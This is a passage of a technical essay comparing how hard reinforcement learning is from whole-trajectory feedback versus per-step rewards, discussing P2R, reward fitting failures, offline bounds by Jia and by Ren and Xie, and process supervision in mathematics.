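ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the ReLU term contributes only if a = v. With per-step feedback, the problem is easy because the second reward reveals x, a linear function of the unknown vector v. Each choice therefore provides information about all the others, and about d²/ε² episodes are enough.

With outcome feedback, the learner sees only the sum. The two terms in x cancel, which leaves

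2/3 + ReLU(x − 2/3)/3.

This is 0.667 for every wrong choice and 0.778 for the right one. Each wrong choice rules out only one vector, so the learner has to try them one by one. The set can contain about 1.5^(d/2) vectors, which is about 640 million for d = 100 and 4 × 10¹⁷ for d = 200. With per-step feedback and ε = 0.1, the learner needs 1 million episodes for d = 100 and 4 million for d = 200, ignoring constants.

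Comparing whole trajectories is no better, because all wrong choices have the same total reward. The oracle's answer is a fair coin toss unless one of the two choices being compared is v.

The positive result of Chen and colleagues still holds, because their bound is exponential here too. Every policy can start with a different vector, so C_cov is at least N. The example is contrived, since the second reward has to cancel most of the first. But each reward on its own is a well-behaved function of a linear score, so simple per-step rewards do not guarantee an easy problem when people judge only the total.

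### Why this doesn't contradict P2R

P2R's theorem still holds here, but its bound on the number of comparisons becomes enormous because it depends on the eluder dimension of the rewards that the oracle judges. If the oracle judges whole trajectories, each candidate reward has the same value on every trajectory except one. This is Russo and Van Roy's case in which exactly one of n actions gives a reward, and the dimension is about N. The exponential lower bound here applies to every algorithm, so the difficulty is not just an artifact of using the eluder dimension, which can be too pessimistic for ReLU functions.

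P2R also needs no more episodes than the wrapped algorithm would need with real rewards. But an algorithm that receives only the total reward of each trajectory already needs exponentially many episodes. OMLE's bound on the number of episodes reflects this, because it also contains the eluder dimension of the trajectory rewards.

P2R's theorem therefore relates preferences to rewards at the same level of detail. Learning from comparisons of whole trajectories is no harder than learning from whole-trajectory rewards, apart from the overhead already discussed. But it can be exponentially harder than learning from a reward at every step, which is the usual setting in standard reinforcement learning. If people could compare single state-action pairs, P2R would need only polynomially many comparisons in this example, because each per-step reward has a small eluder dimension.

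### When fitting the reward first fails

Chen and colleagues construct a small problem in which fitting a per-step reward to whole-trajectory feedback, then giving the fitted rewards to an ordinary algorithm such as GOLF, never finds the best policy. The problem has two steps, and only the second choice, left or right, affects the reward.

| | First step | Second step, left | Second step, right |
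|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| False reward | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Turning left is better, with a total of 0.40 against 0.39. But if the learner has only ever turned right, both reward functions predict the observed total of 0.39. Suppose the fitting step picks the false one and labels the two steps 0 and 0.39. Every candidate value function in the example that assigns 0.39 to turning right assigns 0.38 to turning left, so GOLF turns right again. The new episode provides no evidence against the false reward, and the learner stays 0.01 short of the best policy forever.

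The loss is small, and the example assumes that the fitting step resolves every tie in the worst way. Still, more data of the same kind can't help. The joint algorithm avoids this problem because it chooses the reward and the value function together. Once the data have ruled out candidates that predict higher totals, the algorithm prefers the true reward, whose highest predicted total is 0.40, to the false one, whose highest is 0.39. The learner then turns left and sees a total of 0.40, where the false reward predicted 0.38.

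P2R also fits rewards, but it uses them more cautiously. When people compare whole trajectories, P2R returns one label for the whole trip and never divides it between steps, so the misleading label of 0.39 for turning right doesn't arise. It also doesn't trust a single fitted function. If the stored trajectory τ₀ turned right, the two rewards disagree by 0.02 about a trip that turns left. Provided that the tolerance 2ε₀ is no larger than that, P2R asks the oracle as soon as the algorithm submits such a trip. (Under the logistic link, it takes about 160,000 answers to put a difference of 0.01 two standard errors away from zero.)

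P2R does not itself make the algorithm try turning left. Its theorem assumes that the wrapped algorithm explores properly when given one reward per trajectory. GOLF's guarantee assumes accurate per-step rewards, so the theorem would no longer apply if someone wrapped GOLF and filled in the missing per-step rewards with fitted estimates.

### Learning from logged trajectories

Fitting the reward first works if the data already cover the alternatives. Jia and colleagues study a fixed log of n trajectories, each with its total reward. Their method fits a per-step reward to the totals in half the log, uses it to fill in the missing rewards in the other half, and runs any offline algorithm on the result. If totals lie between 0 and 1 and there are M candidate reward functions, this adds an error of at most order

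H^1.5 √(C ln M/n).

Here C is the largest ratio between how often any policy takes an action in a state and how often the logged policy took it. In the left-or-right example, C is infinite if the logged policy never turned left.

C is defined over single steps. If each logged trajectory has ten steps, with one of two actions picked at random at each step, a particular sequence of actions appears in one of every 1,024 trajectories on average, but each action appears half the time at every step. C is then 2, whereas an analysis based on whole trajectories would use 1,024. The cancellation lemma above shows that the smaller number is enough. Jia and colleagues extend the result to logged comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model and obtain a similar improvement in the analysis of DPO.

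Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much data is needed. Their algorithm, OPAC, evaluates each policy with the least favourable reward and value functions that still fit the log, so the log has to cover only the best policy, not every policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, OPAC needs about H⁴C/ε² trajectories, and in the worst case any method needs at least order H⁴/ε².

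The example behind the lower bound is a chain of H steps with two actions at each step and deterministic transitions. The total reward is between 0 and H, and its label can be as noisy as a coin toss between 0 and H. With n labelled trajectories, the learner can estimate what one action contributes by comparing the average label with and without it, which gives a standard error of order H/√n. It may therefore choose the wrong action at each of the H steps and lose about H/√n each time, or H²/√n in total. Setting this loss equal to ε gives n of order H⁴/ε².

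With per-step rewards, the standard error for each step would be about 1/√n, and the same chain would need only about H²/ε² trajectories, a hundred times fewer for ten steps. Ren and Xie describe the difference as a single factor of H because they compare worst cases, and the known lower bound for per-step rewards is of order H³/ε². The chain would also need fewer trajectories if the label were less noisy, for instance because independent errors at each step partly cancelled.

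For logged comparisons, the leading term again has the form H²√(C/n), multiplied by a constant that depends on the link. Ren and Xie treat the link as fixed, but the constant also depends on the whole range of totals from 0 to H, so under a logistic link it presumably grows very quickly with episode length.

### When the outcome is not a sum

All these guarantees assume that the total is the sum of the step rewards. Ren and Xie also consider an outcome that is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. If one of two actions is right at each of H steps, and the logged actions are random, only one trajectory in 2^H has a positive outcome. Any method then needs on the order of 2^H trajectories, or about a million for 20 steps, although C is only 2. Per-step feedback would reveal the right action at each step almost immediately. Ren and Xie get polynomial bounds for some other ways of combining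 step rewards, as long as differences between step rewards remain visible in the outcome.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared reward models trained on judgments of each step in a language model's mathematical solutions with ones trained on judgments of whole solutions. A large reward model provided both kinds of judgment to keep the comparison controlled. Each trained model was then used to select the best of 500 solutions to a problem. The models trained on step judgments did significantly better at every amount of training data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem.

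Jia and colleagues argue that such gaps probably come from weaknesses in current algorithms, since the two kinds of feedback are statistically equivalent up to polynomial factors. That conclusion seems too strong for mathematics.

A proof is correct only if every step is, so judging it resembles the all-success outcome more than a sum. The theory therefore predicts a large gap. A polynomial factor could also explain a visible gap at these sample sizes.

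### Judges with hidden states

A trajectory's score may also not be a sum of per-step rewards because the judge's state changes along the way. A reader annoyed by an early mistake may judge everything after it more harshly. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* models this with an internal state that changes during the episode, affects the reward, and stays hidden from the learner. A policy that looks only at the current state and step can then do badly. In the paper's example, the agent earns 1 if it takes one action until a certain state first appears and another action from then on. A policy with memory can always earn 1, while a policy without memory earns at most 0.75 on average.

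The same paper uses a combination lock to show how much intermediate feedback helps. The lock has H digits with A options each, and it clicks after a digit only if all the digits so far are right. With feedback after every digit, the learner can find the digits one at a time. If there are six digits with ten options each and every click is audible, this takes at most 60 tries. With feedback only at the end, the learner has a million combinations to search, and the regret of any algorithm over T episodes is at least of order √(A^H T). Even with feedback after every digit, the paper's bounds for methods that learn each step's reward separately are exponential in H. The polynomial guarantee applies to GOLF, which links the values of successive steps, so it can use what it learned about earlier digits.
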